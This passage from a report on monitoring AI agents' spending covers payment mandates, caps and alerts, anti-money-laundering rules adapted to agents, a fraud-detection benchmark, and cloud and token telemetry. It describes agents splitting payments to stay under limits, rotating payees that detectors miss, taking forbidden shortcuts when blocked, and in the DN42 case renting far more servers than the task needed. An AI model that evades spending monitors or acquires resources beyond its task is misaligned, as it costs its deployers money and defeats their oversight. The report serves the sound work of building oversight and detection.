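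The suppliers would also need to see the declaration. The model company knows how many tokens the agent used, and the hosting company knows about the server. To check its part, the model company would need only two figures, the 50,000 tokens per invoice and that month's invoice count. No single supplier could check the ban on new accounts, since the agent might open one with a competitor.

Suppose the deployer tells the agent to "grow the business". Advertising might help, as might a customer database, accounts on five marketplaces or a GPU for making product videos. There is no invoice count from which to estimate spending, so a bill of $31,000 fits the task as well as one of $3,100. The deployer can still set a budget, but reaching it doesn't show that the agent bought more than the task needed. A supplier could check purchases more closely against a narrower declaration, such as $2,000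 a month for advertising on two named platforms, but the deployer would then have to decide how to grow the business instead of leaving that to the agent.

### Padding, changes and unwanted purchases

Deployers have a good reason to exaggerate what their agents need. A business that has had a payment refused on a busy day will probably ask for a higher limit next time, and a higher limit costs it nothing. If the invoice firm declares 5,000 invoices instead of 2,000, its limit rises from $3,100 to $7,600. A supplier that can see both the limit and the spending might notice that the firm uses only a fifth of its limit month after month. Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandates, so it could also inflate the limit. The owner has to approve each mandate, but may stop reading them if there are several a day.

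Honest declarations go out of date too. A new client might bring another 4,000 invoices, which the formula covers, or the deployer might ask the agent to run the payroll, which requires a new declaration. The payments company Dakota lets only a recognised signer amend an agent's mandate. Anyone who adds a payee also needs to check that the mandate has an overall ceiling, because otherwise each payee has its own budget and the agent's total spending can rise without anyone changing an amount. Stripe's limit for each provider has the same weakness. A supplier would also benefit from seeing old versions of a mandate, since a task that expands every month may deserve a closer look even if someone signed each change.

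A purchase can also stay within every limit and still be one the user did not want. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer accurately records an order from the user's account, the payment service accurately records a charge, and the agent's provider accurately records the instruction not to buy. But weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent general permission to make purchases, and the retailer sees only that permission.

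Luitel wants the agent's provider to turn each instruction into signed limits that the other companies can check before they act. For the shirt, these might allow 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. In Luitel's reading, the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects different companies' records.

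American Express has promised to protect cardholders from agents' errors. That should help the person with the unwanted shirt, but it may do little for detection, because a refund can close the case before anyone checks whether the agent often buys things it was told not to.

### Caps before payment, alerts afterwards

A hard cap is a limit that a payment system enforces before the money moves. Gong recommends placing simple limits, such as spending caps, lists of approved suppliers and time windows, as close to the agent's wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the software directing the agent misbehaves. Gong leaves questions that need judgement, such as whether a supplier is suitable, to be handled through logs, alerts and human review.

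AP2's designers rely on limits for a similar reason. They assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text an agent reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent may still choose a bad product, but the limits cap how much it can lose.

For the invoice agent, a cap of $3,100 would block a $10,000 charge to that card, while a review at the end of the month would find such a charge only after the money had gone. But the cap would not prevent $1,500 of unnecessary spending below it, and it might stop the agent in the middle of a legitimate busy week. An alert lets the work continue while someone investigates. The deployer could use both, with an alert at $1,860 (1.2 times the expected cost) and a cap at $3,100.

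A cap works only if the payment system adds up the spending correctly. Dakota subtracts scheduled payments from the budget before they fall due, and applies its per-payee limits and the agent's overall limits at the same time. AP2 is weaker because it forbids an agent to use one open mandate for several overlapping purchases but relies on the agent's own software to follow this rule. Wallets and card networks may reject the extra purchases, but they don't have to.

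A cap might also lead some agents to look for another card. The models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the approved route was closed. Those tests did not involve payment caps, but a cap similarly closes an approved route. Letting the agent ask a human for more money, as in the Kinexys pilot, gives it a legitimate alternative. A refused payment is also useful evidence, although the wallet's records won't show what the agent then buys with a different card.

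## Monitoring payments: how anti-money-laundering systems work and how far they carry over

If an agent's second card comes from the same bank as its first, the bank will see payments from both. Banks monitor transactions mainly because the law requires them to look for money laundering, in which criminals pass off the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. The same software could in principle flag an agent that buys too much, but it would need different rules and some data that banks don't have.

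### From a customer's profile to a report

Monitoring starts with the customer's profile. The online shop's profile includes the $5,000 in monthly card receipts it told the bank to expect. The bank adds the shop's payment history over time and may compare the shop with similar businesses.

Software then checks the shop's payments against a set of rules. Banks keep their real thresholds secret and vary them by type of customer, but three typical rules might look like this:

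- Amount: alert on any outgoing transfer above $10,000.
- Frequency: alert if more than five new senders pay into the account within seven days.
- Departure from profile: alert if a month's receipts are more than three times the expected figure.

Suppose six strangers each send the shop $3,000 in one week, and two days later the shop sends $17,000 abroad. All three rules produce an alert because the transfer is above $10,000, the shop has six new senders, and the $18,000 it received is 3.6 times its expected receipts.

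Many banks also use statistical models. A simple one measures how far a month's total is from the customer's average. If the shop's monthly receipts average $5,000 with a standard deviation of $800, a month of $9,000 is five standard deviations above average and would stand out even though it breaks none of the rules. More complex models learn from past cases which combinations of details led to a report.

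An analyst reviews the alert, reads the shop's file, looks up the senders and perhaps asks for invoices. If the analyst finds, for example, that the shop sold furniture to six cafés and paid a factory in Portugal, the analyst records this and closes the alert. If nothing explains the payments, an investigator decides whether to file a suspicious activity report.

US banks must report payments of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve criminal money or an attempt to evade reporting rules. They must also report a payment that is unusual for the customer if they look into it and find no reasonable explanation. They generally have 30 days to file the report after they detect the suspicious facts, and they may not tell the customer about it.

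The bank uses the results to adjust its rules. If analysts dismiss 98 of every 100 alerts from one rule, the bank may raise that rule's threshold. It may also examine a sample of payments just below the threshold to see what the rule misses. But the authorities rarely tell a bank what became of a report, so the bank learns much more about what its analysts found suspicious than about who was laundering money.

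### Three rules rewritten for an agent

Each of the bank's rules has a rough equivalent for the invoice agent, whose baseline is $50 plus $0.75 per invoice ($1,550 in a normal month) and no new accounts:

| Laundering rule | Rule for an agent | Alert for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a transfer | Spending against the baseline | More than 1.2 times the expected cost |
| New senders in a week | New suppliers or accounts in a week | Any at all |
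| Departure from profile | Share of spending that buys lasting capacity | More than 10% |

The spending rule works better if the software applies it as the work proceeds. After 600 invoices the agent should have spent $50 + (600 × $0.75) = $500, so the alert would come at $600. An agent that had spent $900 by then would trigger it. If the software checked only for a monthly total above $1,860, the same agent, spending at the same rate, would process about 1,280 invoices before triggering an alert.

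The rule on new suppliers needs a different threshold for each task, because the shop's agent may have good reason to try a new packaging company, while the invoice agent has no reason to try any new supplier. A new agent will also break the rule in its first week, when it may have to open all its accounts, unless the deployer lists them in advance. Free accounts are harder to count because no money moves, but some sellers still ask for a card and check it with a zero-value request, which leaves a small trace at the bank that issued the card.

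The third rule concerns what the agent will still have when the current work is finished. Prepaid computing credits, reserved servers and domain names count as lasting capacity, but tokens the agent has already used to read invoices do not.

share = spending on lasting capacity ÷ total spending

In a normal month the only lasting item is the $50 server, so the share is 50 ÷ 1,550, or about 3%. If the agent also buys $300 of prepaid computing credits, its total rises to $1,850, just under the spending rule's alert threshold of $1,860. But the share rises to 350 ÷ 1,850, or about 19%.

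This is the most useful of the three rules for finding an agent that is stockpiling, but it can mislead. If the agent saves money by paying $480 for a year's hosting instead of $50 a month, the share for that month is 24%. Spread over the year, the hosting costs $40 a month and the share falls below 3%. To make that correction, whoever runs the rule has to know that the $480 covered a year, and banks usually don't know this.

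### Which company holds the data

The rules need more than a list of amounts. The table compares three kinds of company that might run them. The third kind issues stablecoins, which are digital tokens the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar each.

| Data needed | Card processor | Bank that issued the card | Stablecoin issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and time | For payments it handles | For everything paid from the account | For every public transfer of its coin |
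| Who received the money | Yes | Yes | A wallet address |
| Who the deployer is | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the deployer deals with it directly |
| Whether an agent paid | If the payment protocol includes it | Rarely | No |
| What the agent bought | If the seller sends it | Rarely | No |
| Invoices handled so far | No | No | No |
| Stated task | No | Only the type of business | No |

A card processor works for the seller, so it sees that seller's sales but little of what the buyer purchases elsewhere. The bank sees the buyer's spending across sellers but little of each seller's other sales. It can add up the deployer's spending and count new payees, so it is the best placed of the three to run the first two rules if the deployer sends it the baseline and the invoice count. It can't run the third rule while a cloud purchase appears as a single sum.

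A stablecoin issuer can follow its coins from one address to the next on a public blockchain, including payments between people it doesn't know. But an address doesn't show who owns it, and one deployer may have hundreds. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, puts licensed issuers under anti-money-laundering law, but their customer checks would still mainly cover people who buy coins from the issuer or redeem coins with it.

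Payment records can identify the agent if the payment system was designed for agents. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, examined live payment data and found an agent identifier on every settled payment. Only 0.47% also had an identifier for the session, the run of actions that the payment was part of. A company could use such records to total each agent's spending, but they would rarely show directly which payments belonged to the same piece of work.

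### Lawful money, openly spent

Anti-money-laundering rules are designed to detect money with a criminal origin or attempts to hide where money goes. Typical signs are cash that doesn't fit the business, or funds that arrive and leave the same day. An agent that rents too many servers may show none of these signs. Its money comes from the deployer's sales, and it pays a well-known cloud company under the deployer's real name.

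Terrorist financing is a closer precedent, though not an encouraging one. The money may be lawful and the amounts small, and its purpose is what matters. The staff of the 9/11 Commission concluded that the hijackers' transactions had given their banks no good reason to file a report. Better analysis won't help much if a payment looks ordinary and the bank doesn't know its purpose.

Some agents would conceal their purchases, for example by structuring them (splitting them so that each stays below a limit). Anti-money-laundering rules would be more useful against these agents. But a monitoring system that flagged only concealment would miss an agent that hid nothing because it didn't recognize that it was doing anything wrong.

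Banks also have a legal duty to look for laundering, and after decades of doing so they can draw on many past cases and on typologies, which are published descriptions of how criminals move money. Nobody has an equivalent collection for agents that acquire too many resources. This matters most for statistical models, which can be trained to identify unusual agents without confirmed cases, but not to identify which of those agents are a problem. A declared baseline is a better starting point because it requires no past cases, although it depends on the deployer being honest.

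Reporting may also be too slow for agents. A bank has 30 days to file a report, and if an agent's spending doubled every week, as in the earlier illustration, it would be almost 20 times as high by the end of that period.

### A test of fraud detectors on agents' payments

*Agentic Commerce Bench* is the closest thing to a test of monitoring on agents. Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, released it in September 2026 to measure how well software detects fraud when agents spend money. It covers fraud that takes value from agents, but does not test whether software can detect agents acquiring resources.

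The payments use x402, a protocol in which a server answers a request with a price and the agent pays before it gets the result. Srivastava and Paul generated artificial sessions, using prices from 1,647 real service operations and failure rates from 1,068 real settlements. They added 20 classes of fraud or misbehaviour and ran their detectors. Seven detectors examined the payment data, including prices, payees, past behaviour and duplicate charges, and others examined the agent's written reasoning.

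| Family | Share of sessions flagged in each class |
|---|---|
| Breaking a fixed rule | Over the limit 90%; too many payments 11%; outside the agent's domain 3%; substituted payee 6%; reused payment key 96%; identity mismatch 100% |
| Evasion, with each payment within policy | Gradual increases 89%; structuring 53%; rotating payees 0%; disguised services 6% |
| Fraud by a genuine seller | Overcharging 3%; price discrimination 6%; phantom fees 0%; charges added in steps 43%; repeat charges after retries 100%; a cheaper service than the agent paid for 4% |
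| Problems with the agent | Obeying injected instructions 38%; planning evasion 72%; actions that don't match stated intentions 59%; poisoned tool descriptions 35% |

The detectors also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, so a class counts as detected only if they flagged a clearly higher share of its sessions. They did no better than chance on eight of the 20 classes. These figures are rough because most classes had only about 30 sessions, with a typical margin of error of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

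The overcharging result shows the limits of identity checks. A seller with the correct web domain and payment address could deliver what the agent ordered but charge 30% more than its own listed price. It would pass an identity check because it is who it claims to be. Six of the 20 classes involve a genuine seller like this one.

Overcharging is hard to detect with a price check because honest prices vary too. In the benchmark, 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, while overcharging sellers asked for 1.15 to 1.70 times the quote. To keep false alarms within their limit, Srivastava and Paul had to allow prices up to 1.45 times the quote. Most of the overcharging fell within that range or was hard to tell from honest variation.

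Identity checks are no better at catching an agent that buys too much because, as Srivastava and Paul point out, the party holding a delegated credential is the one it was issued to.

None of the 20 classes is an agent that buys more than its task needs, but some resemble the three rewritten rules. The detectors caught 90% of payments over an agent's limit, which is mildly encouraging for the spending rule. They missed almost all rotating payees and purchases outside the agent's domain, which is a bad sign for the other two rules. This comparison is weak evidence because the sessions are artificial and different detectors might do better. The benchmark also doesn't score detection at the level of the deployer, where a surplus should be easiest to see because a monitor could track spending across the whole organisation and compare one agent with the deployer's other agents.

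Two of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The identity-mismatch detector only compares two names, which always match in honest traffic. The duplicate-charge detector caught every seller that exploited retries, but it also flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident, because it detects double payment whether or not there is fraud. A rule that counts servers would have the same trouble distinguishing an agent that is deliberately acquiring resources from a misconfigured script.

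A security scanner built to detect attacks on AI models missed an agent's plan to evade a payment limit. Srivastava and Paul tested garak, a widely used scanner, on a sentence in which the agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under the limit. Garak gave the sentence a score of zero, though it correctly gave the maximum score to a standard jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules). A language model acting as judge gave the payment plan 0.95 and the jailbreak zero.

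Human review also costs far more than a tiny payment is worth. The median real payment was $0.007, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much. Srivastava and Paul conclude that at this scale a person can review an agent once enough evidence has built up, but can't review each payment. That conclusion depends on payment size, and detection costs less than the payments are worth once the median rises above around $0.05. Shopping agents make far larger purchases. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent average more than $200. For resource acquisition, reviewing the agent makes more sense whatever the payment size, because a surplus builds up over many payments.

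### Banks that want labels and banks that block agents

Banks often can't tell whether a customer or the customer's agent is using an account. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts, and that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. Unless the bank detects the agent, its records will show an ordinary login by the customer.

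In September 2026, six banks warned that AI shopping agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks were NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. They were worried about agents that ask customers for card details and type them straight into websites. They plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including mandatory disclosure when an agent is involved in a transaction.

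Disclosure would fill one of the gaps in the table above. If every agent payment carried a label, a bank could total the agents' spending separately and notice if it tripled while the owner's stayed the same. The bank still wouldn't know what the agents were for. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), the six banks also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave and what happened before and after payment. That record would be much more useful than a label if it covered the whole task, not just one purchase, and the bank could read it before a dispute started.

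The banks may have limited influence over the format. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already moving ahead. Mastercard similarly argues that card issuers and merchants can detect fraud patterns better if they can see that an agent led the purchase.

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), by contrast, told customers on 27 October 2026 that it would block third-party personal agents. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) gives the bank's reasons as fraud and consumer harm. An internal memo also mentioned legal liability and agents that go beyond what customers expect, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Bank of Montreal told the Canadian Press that it doesn't let agents use its digital services or make transactions either,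 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that CIBC and TD also block agents.

RBC's block covers direct access to services behind a customer login, such as online banking. If it works, an agent can't log in to transfer money, which removes one way to acquire resources. As described, the block doesn't stop an agent from paying a cloud company with an RBC card, though RBC would still have a record of the charge. But RBC gives up the chance to watch agents that identify themselves. The remaining agents will be those that appear to be the customer, and they are harder to monitor. RBC can still learn from a blocked login that the customer has an agent, which would be worth adding to the customer's profile.

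The US broker Charles Schwab has chosen something in between. 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), a Chinese report, says outside agents can look up balances and research through a dedicated Schwab server but can't move money. Schwab's chief executive said that neither the broker nor the customer controls these agents, so nobody knows who would be responsible if something went wrong. A dedicated server should make it easy to separate agents' requests from people's. Its records would be a good source of data on what agents look at, but they wouldn't show a surplus because agents can't spend anything there.

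### Who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet

A bank monitors customers, so an alert about an agent has to go into a customer's file. For an ordinary bank account, that customer is the deployer who opened it. The agent is closer to an employee with a company card. It can choose what to buy, but it can't enter into a contract with the bank.

The answer is less obvious for a "digital wallet", a term that *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses for delegated payment credentials, accounts in which a company holds the money, and wallets on a blockchain. With a delegated card credential, the customer is the cardholder. If a company holds the money, its customer is normally whoever opened the account and passed its checks, even if the agent makes every payment.

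A blockchain wallet may not be tied to a customer of any company. Anyone can create a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, without asking a company, and whoever has a wallet's key can spend its money. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, in which the language model can control the key directly. A stablecoin issuer may then see payments from a wallet with no name attached. The deployer may still own the money and be legally responsible for the agent, but a company won't necessarily have checked who the deployer is.

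Mao and colleagues also distinguish four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages money without human approval of individual transactions. The bank's customer is the same person at every level, but knows less about the payments as the agent's autonomy increases. When an analyst calls to ask about 11 new hosting accounts, a deployer at the highest level may be as surprised as the analyst. A customer who can't explain the payments looks guilty in a laundering case, but this deployer's surprise might be honest, and it would then be the best evidence so far that the agent had exceeded its task.

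A paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, identifies possible gaps in how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to payments that AI agents start. The Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but it generally doesn't protect a consumer who gave another "person" the means of access, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear whether software counts as a person for this purpose. The answer affects who bears the loss, and therefore how hard a bank will try to find out whether an agent made the payment.

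One deployer may also run several agents from the same account. If five agents each spend $300 more than they need, the bank sees one customer who has spent an extra $1,500 and can't tell whether one agent is responsible or all of them. Giving each agent its own card would easily solve this. With x402, even the seller may have no customer file, because the protocol lets an agent pay for computing services without opening an account. The seller knows which wallet paid and what it bought, but may not know whose wallet it is.

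## Monitoring cloud accounts and compute use

A cloud provider knows much more than a bank about what an agent buys, because it has to deliver the purchase. It starts each machine, issues each access key and counts the hours of use, all without opening the customer's files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to oversee AI chips and rates these billing and configuration records as usable now. According to Ansari, their main weakness is that each provider has only its own records.

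### What a provider records, and how soon

| Record | What it can reveal about an agent | When the provider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts and access keys | More accounts or credentials than the task needs | Within minutes |
| Machines started | How many, how large and where | Within minutes |
| Chip-hours | How long the agent keeps the capacity | As a running total |
| Tokens | How much the agent uses its model | With each response |
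| Network volume | Unusually heavy traffic in or out | As the data flows |
| Chip activity and power | What kind of computing the chips are doing | Within seconds, if the provider collects it |
| Charges | What everything costs | Up to a day later |

The first two rows and the last one are based on AWS, as described in InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records a machine's launch within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to reach the customer's billing data. Other providers may be faster or slower.

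Billing data arrives late, but the provider already knows which machines it is running. As soon as they start, it could use their list prices to make a rough estimate of the hourly cost, before the first charge appears. The estimate would miss discounts and anything priced by volume, but it would be good enough to detect that a shop that usually spends $80 a month had started spending $80 an hour.

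Some of the more detailed logs are optional. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion survey on overseeing AI models in use, reports that Google's cloud always logs administrative actions but logs access to data only if the customer turns those logs on. An investigator might therefore find a reliable record that an agent changed the account's settings, but no record of what data it accessed afterwards.

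### Counting the computation

Machines differ in speed, so a count of machines or hours can mislead. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that providers calculate the total computation each customer receives:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer actually uses. Suppose the shop's agent rents eight AI chips for a day and uses 30% of their speed. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (a round number, close to an H100's speed), the total is:

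10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400 × 8 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations

A provider that can't measure utilisation can assume a standard figure or estimate it from the chips' power use. Assuming 40% utilisation gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Full utilisation gives 6.9 × 10²⁰, the most the customer could have done with those chips that day. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider then add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed.

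The formula is hardly necessary for the shop. Eight chips running for a day use 192 chip-hours, or $480 at $2.50 per chip-hour, which is already far above the shop's monthly baseline. The formula is more useful for comparing customers who rent different chips, or for applying a legal threshold expressed in operations.

It also covers only AI accelerators, so an agent that rents a hundred ordinary servers would have a total of zero. The proposed reports would also be too slow to catch an agent, because providers would send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security, or to accredited auditors, only twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed the reports to enforce export controls, and suggest limiting them to heavy users in high-risk countries. But a provider could calculate the same total every hour for its own use.

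Another of their proposals comes closer to comparing an agent's compute use with its task. The customer would declare its line of business and what it wants the compute for, and an auditor would check the declaration against company registers and annual reports. The auditor might question unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, for example. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a determined buyer can set up a front company in a business that plausibly needs a lot of compute. That objection is weaker when an honest deployer's agent acquires more compute than its task needs, because the deployer has declared its real business and has not invented a reason for the extra compute.

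### Training or inference

A provider can often tell whether a chip is training a model or running one. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output, while running the model, called inference, leaves them unchanged. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations as producing an output, and this affects how the chip uses power and memory.

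In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power, memory use and clock speed. None of these contains the customer's code or data. The software took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from laptop to data-centre chips.

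The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as 30. The classifier was less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on one type of data-centre chip and tested on another, it stayed above 90% accuracy, but when trained only on a consumer chip, it often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore need to train it on examples from the hardware it rents out. The provider could also adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training runs.

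Someone who can attach a probe to the hardware may be able to identify its workload without the chip's own readings or the operator's cooperation. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, the researchers' software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

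That partly answers a doubt Ansari raised in April, in the survey of chip oversight, that power data alone could distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. But Ansari was discussing the power use of whole facilities, where many jobs run at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses this harder problem using simulated power data, for lack of real data from a data centre, so it is too early to say how well such a detector would work on an actual building.

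Even a perfect classifier would only identify the type of computing. If the shop's agent rents a GPU and starts training a model, the shop's owner should probably ask why, although the agent might be adapting an image generator to the shop's product photos. If the GPU is running inference, the classifier would give the same label to answering customers' questions, writing spam and running 20 more copies of the agent.

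### Token records for an agent that rents its model

Many agents never use a GPU directly. The invoice agent sends each request to a model company and pays for the tokens. It trains nothing, so a training detector would never flag it. But it needs a response from the model to choose each step, and the model company meters every request, so inference is the better thing to monitor for this kind of agent.

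Ansari gives a broader reason in *Beyond Training*. Rules on AI compute mostly apply to training, but developers can now get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, try many answers, or use tools and memory. Agents are an example because much of their ability comes from software that calls the same model repeatedly.

Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail, and AWS's Bedrock more briefly. All four count the tokens in each request and already bill customers by these counts. Anthropic's record, for instance, separates input, output, material reused from a temporary store (the cache) and the tokens the model uses for reasoning before it answers. The companies can also trace requests to an authenticated account.

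These details could reveal a change that is hard to see in the total. The invoice agent uses 100 million tokens in a normal month. Suppose 10 million of them are reasoning tokens, because matching invoices is fairly simple. The agent then begins a second project that uses 20 million tokens, including 12 million reasoning tokens.

Normal month: 10 ÷ 100 = 10% reasoning

With the second project: 22 ÷ 120 ≈ 18% reasoning

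The month's bill is still just below the threshold for the spending alert, but the reasoning share has nearly doubled. The cause could well be innocent, such as a batch of difficult invoices, a new version of the model or a setting that makes the model think for longer. (Google lets customers choose among four levels of thinking for its Gemini 3 models.) The model company could rule out the last two by checking its own records, but it would have to ask the deployer about the invoices.

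Request times can also reveal unexpected use of an account, and checking them doesn't require reading the requests. If the agent is supposed to process invoices one at a time, 30 simultaneous requests suggest that something else is using the account or that the agent has started running in parallel.

The companies keep some records for only a limited time. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to retain no data. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. Someone investigating a surplus that built up over a year would probably have to rely on old invoices and usage totals. None of these companies provides energy figures for each request, so an investigator can't yet use such figures to connect a data centre's power readings to a particular agent.

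Ansari considers token counting ready for use, but rates it as only partly adequate or worse in some of the situations where the deployer or user is working against it. Token counting also works only if the agent buys from a commercial model company. If the agent downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented GPU, the GPU provider sees chip-hours and power use but no token counts, and has to classify workloads instead.

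### Five servers for a hobby network

The clearest public case of an agent renting too much involves ordinary servers. DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise the technology that connects the main parts of the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces a message that an AI agent posted in the network's online registry on 9 May 2026. The agent introduced itself as friendly and said its user wanted it to join DN42 and create an index of the network. The deadline was the following week, when its AWS access key would expire.

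The agent asked the administrators to register it because its instructions did not allow it to write code in shared repositories. They told it to read the guide and closed the request. Within two hours, members were worrying in the DN42 chat channel that an "index" might involve port scanning (testing which services each computer on the network is running).

The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent selected five m8g.12xlarge servers for the job, along with load balancers, which spread traffic between machines, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The setup was meant to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare machines in case some failed.

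AWS lists the m8g.12xlarge with 48 virtual processors, 192 gibibytes of memory and a 22.5 gigabit-per-second network connection. By those specifications, one of these servers would have met the agent's speed target, and the other four were unnecessary. DN42 members thought a $5-a-month virtual server could handle the whole job. Most computers on DN42 are small virtual servers too, so a scanner that fast would have been of little use.

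The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. By then AWS had charged the operator's card $6,531.30, about 1,300 times the monthly price of the $5 server. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894.

Five servers alone would not have cost that much. In April 2026, Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* listed a server four times as large at $8.617 an hour in AWS's Virginia region, which suggests about $2.15 an hour for each of the five.

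5 × $2.15 × 24 hours ≈ $258

That leaves nearly $6,300. InfoQ attributes this to the agent repeatedly applying its template (the file that tells AWS what to build), which made AWS build another copy of everything each time. If the whole bill had been for servers, the agent would have needed 126 of them running for the full day, or about 25 sets of five.

Outgoing data may have contributed too, since AWS charges for data that leaves its network. One heading in Lan Tian's write-up is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" ("egress" means outgoing data). At an assumed $0.09 per gigabyte, $6,300 would pay for 70,000 gigabytes. Sending that much in a day takes an average of about 6.5 gigabits per second, a third of the speed the agent was aiming for. Either explanation could therefore account for the missing money on its own, but a mixture seems most likely. The load balancers and Lambda functions would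 also have added something, but InfoQ doesn't give a breakdown.

AWS could have detected the problem earliest from its log of new machines, which would have shown the five large servers within minutes and the same set again each time the agent reapplied the template. The cost data would have shown the servers up to a day later, about when the operator saw the card charge. A count of AI operations would not have registered them, because they had no AI chips.

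AWS would have needed to know the agent's task to recognise the first five servers as a problem, since a small software company might rent the same five for good reasons. The agent had written its task down, but in a hobbyists' registry that AWS had no reason to read. AWS could have questioned the repeated copies without knowing anything about DN42, because few customers intend to build the same thing many times.

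The agent acquired far more than its task needed, but there is no sign that it acquired the servers for any other purpose. It seems to have badly overestimated what the job required and then repeated an expensive mistake. It also told the DN42 administrators that it couldn't write code in their repository without explicit permission, so it was apparently following at least one of its operator's rules, but nobody had given it a rule about how much to rent.

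### A bill from stolen keys

A second case from InfoQ looks similar on a bank statement. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month one day received a charge of $14,000. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, which rents out AI models. Attackers had stolen the agency's access keys from a server and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models at its expense.

The chatbot was meant to use Haiku, a small, cheap Claude model, and to cost less than $100. But the stolen keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed a setting that required customers to enable each model separately.

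In this case, no agent had exceeded its task. A large bill is poor evidence of who is spending, since thieves and a confused agent could produce the same total. The activity logs look quite different. The DN42 agent started machines, while the thieves sent requests to models that were already running. The thieves needed no servers of their own, so an alert for new servers would have missed them.

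An alert for every model request would not have worked either, because a chatbot makes them all day. The agency would have needed to count the requests or check which model each one used. If the thieves used a model more expensive than Haiku, their first request to it was already outside the chatbot's baseline.

### When a day's delay matters

In both cases, the customer found out from the card charge. The damage before an alert is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay:

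| Case | Average spending | Cost after 5 minutes | Cost after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $272 an hour | $23 | $6,531 |
| Stolen Bedrock keys | $583 an hour | $49 | $14,000 |
| Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent | $3.13 an hour | $0.26 | $75 |

The figures assume steady spending over 24 hours. The DN42 agent's spending probably accelerated as it made more copies, and the thieves may have used up their $14,000 in much less than a day.

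The one-day delay in billing data hardly matters for the last agent in the table. Even if its spending doubled every week, it would rise by only about 10% in that day. A provider that knew what the agent should be spending could catch a surplus growing this slowly from ordinary bills. The faster records matter more for an agent that can rent 100 machines in a morning and may finish what it is doing before anyone reads the bill.

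### Alerts that go only to the deployer

AWS Budgets lets a customer set a spending limit and choose what happens when spending reaches it, such as a message or an automatic restriction. But it relies on the delayed billing data, so the money has usually been spent by the time it responds. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, complained that the company should make billing "at least 'semi realtime'".

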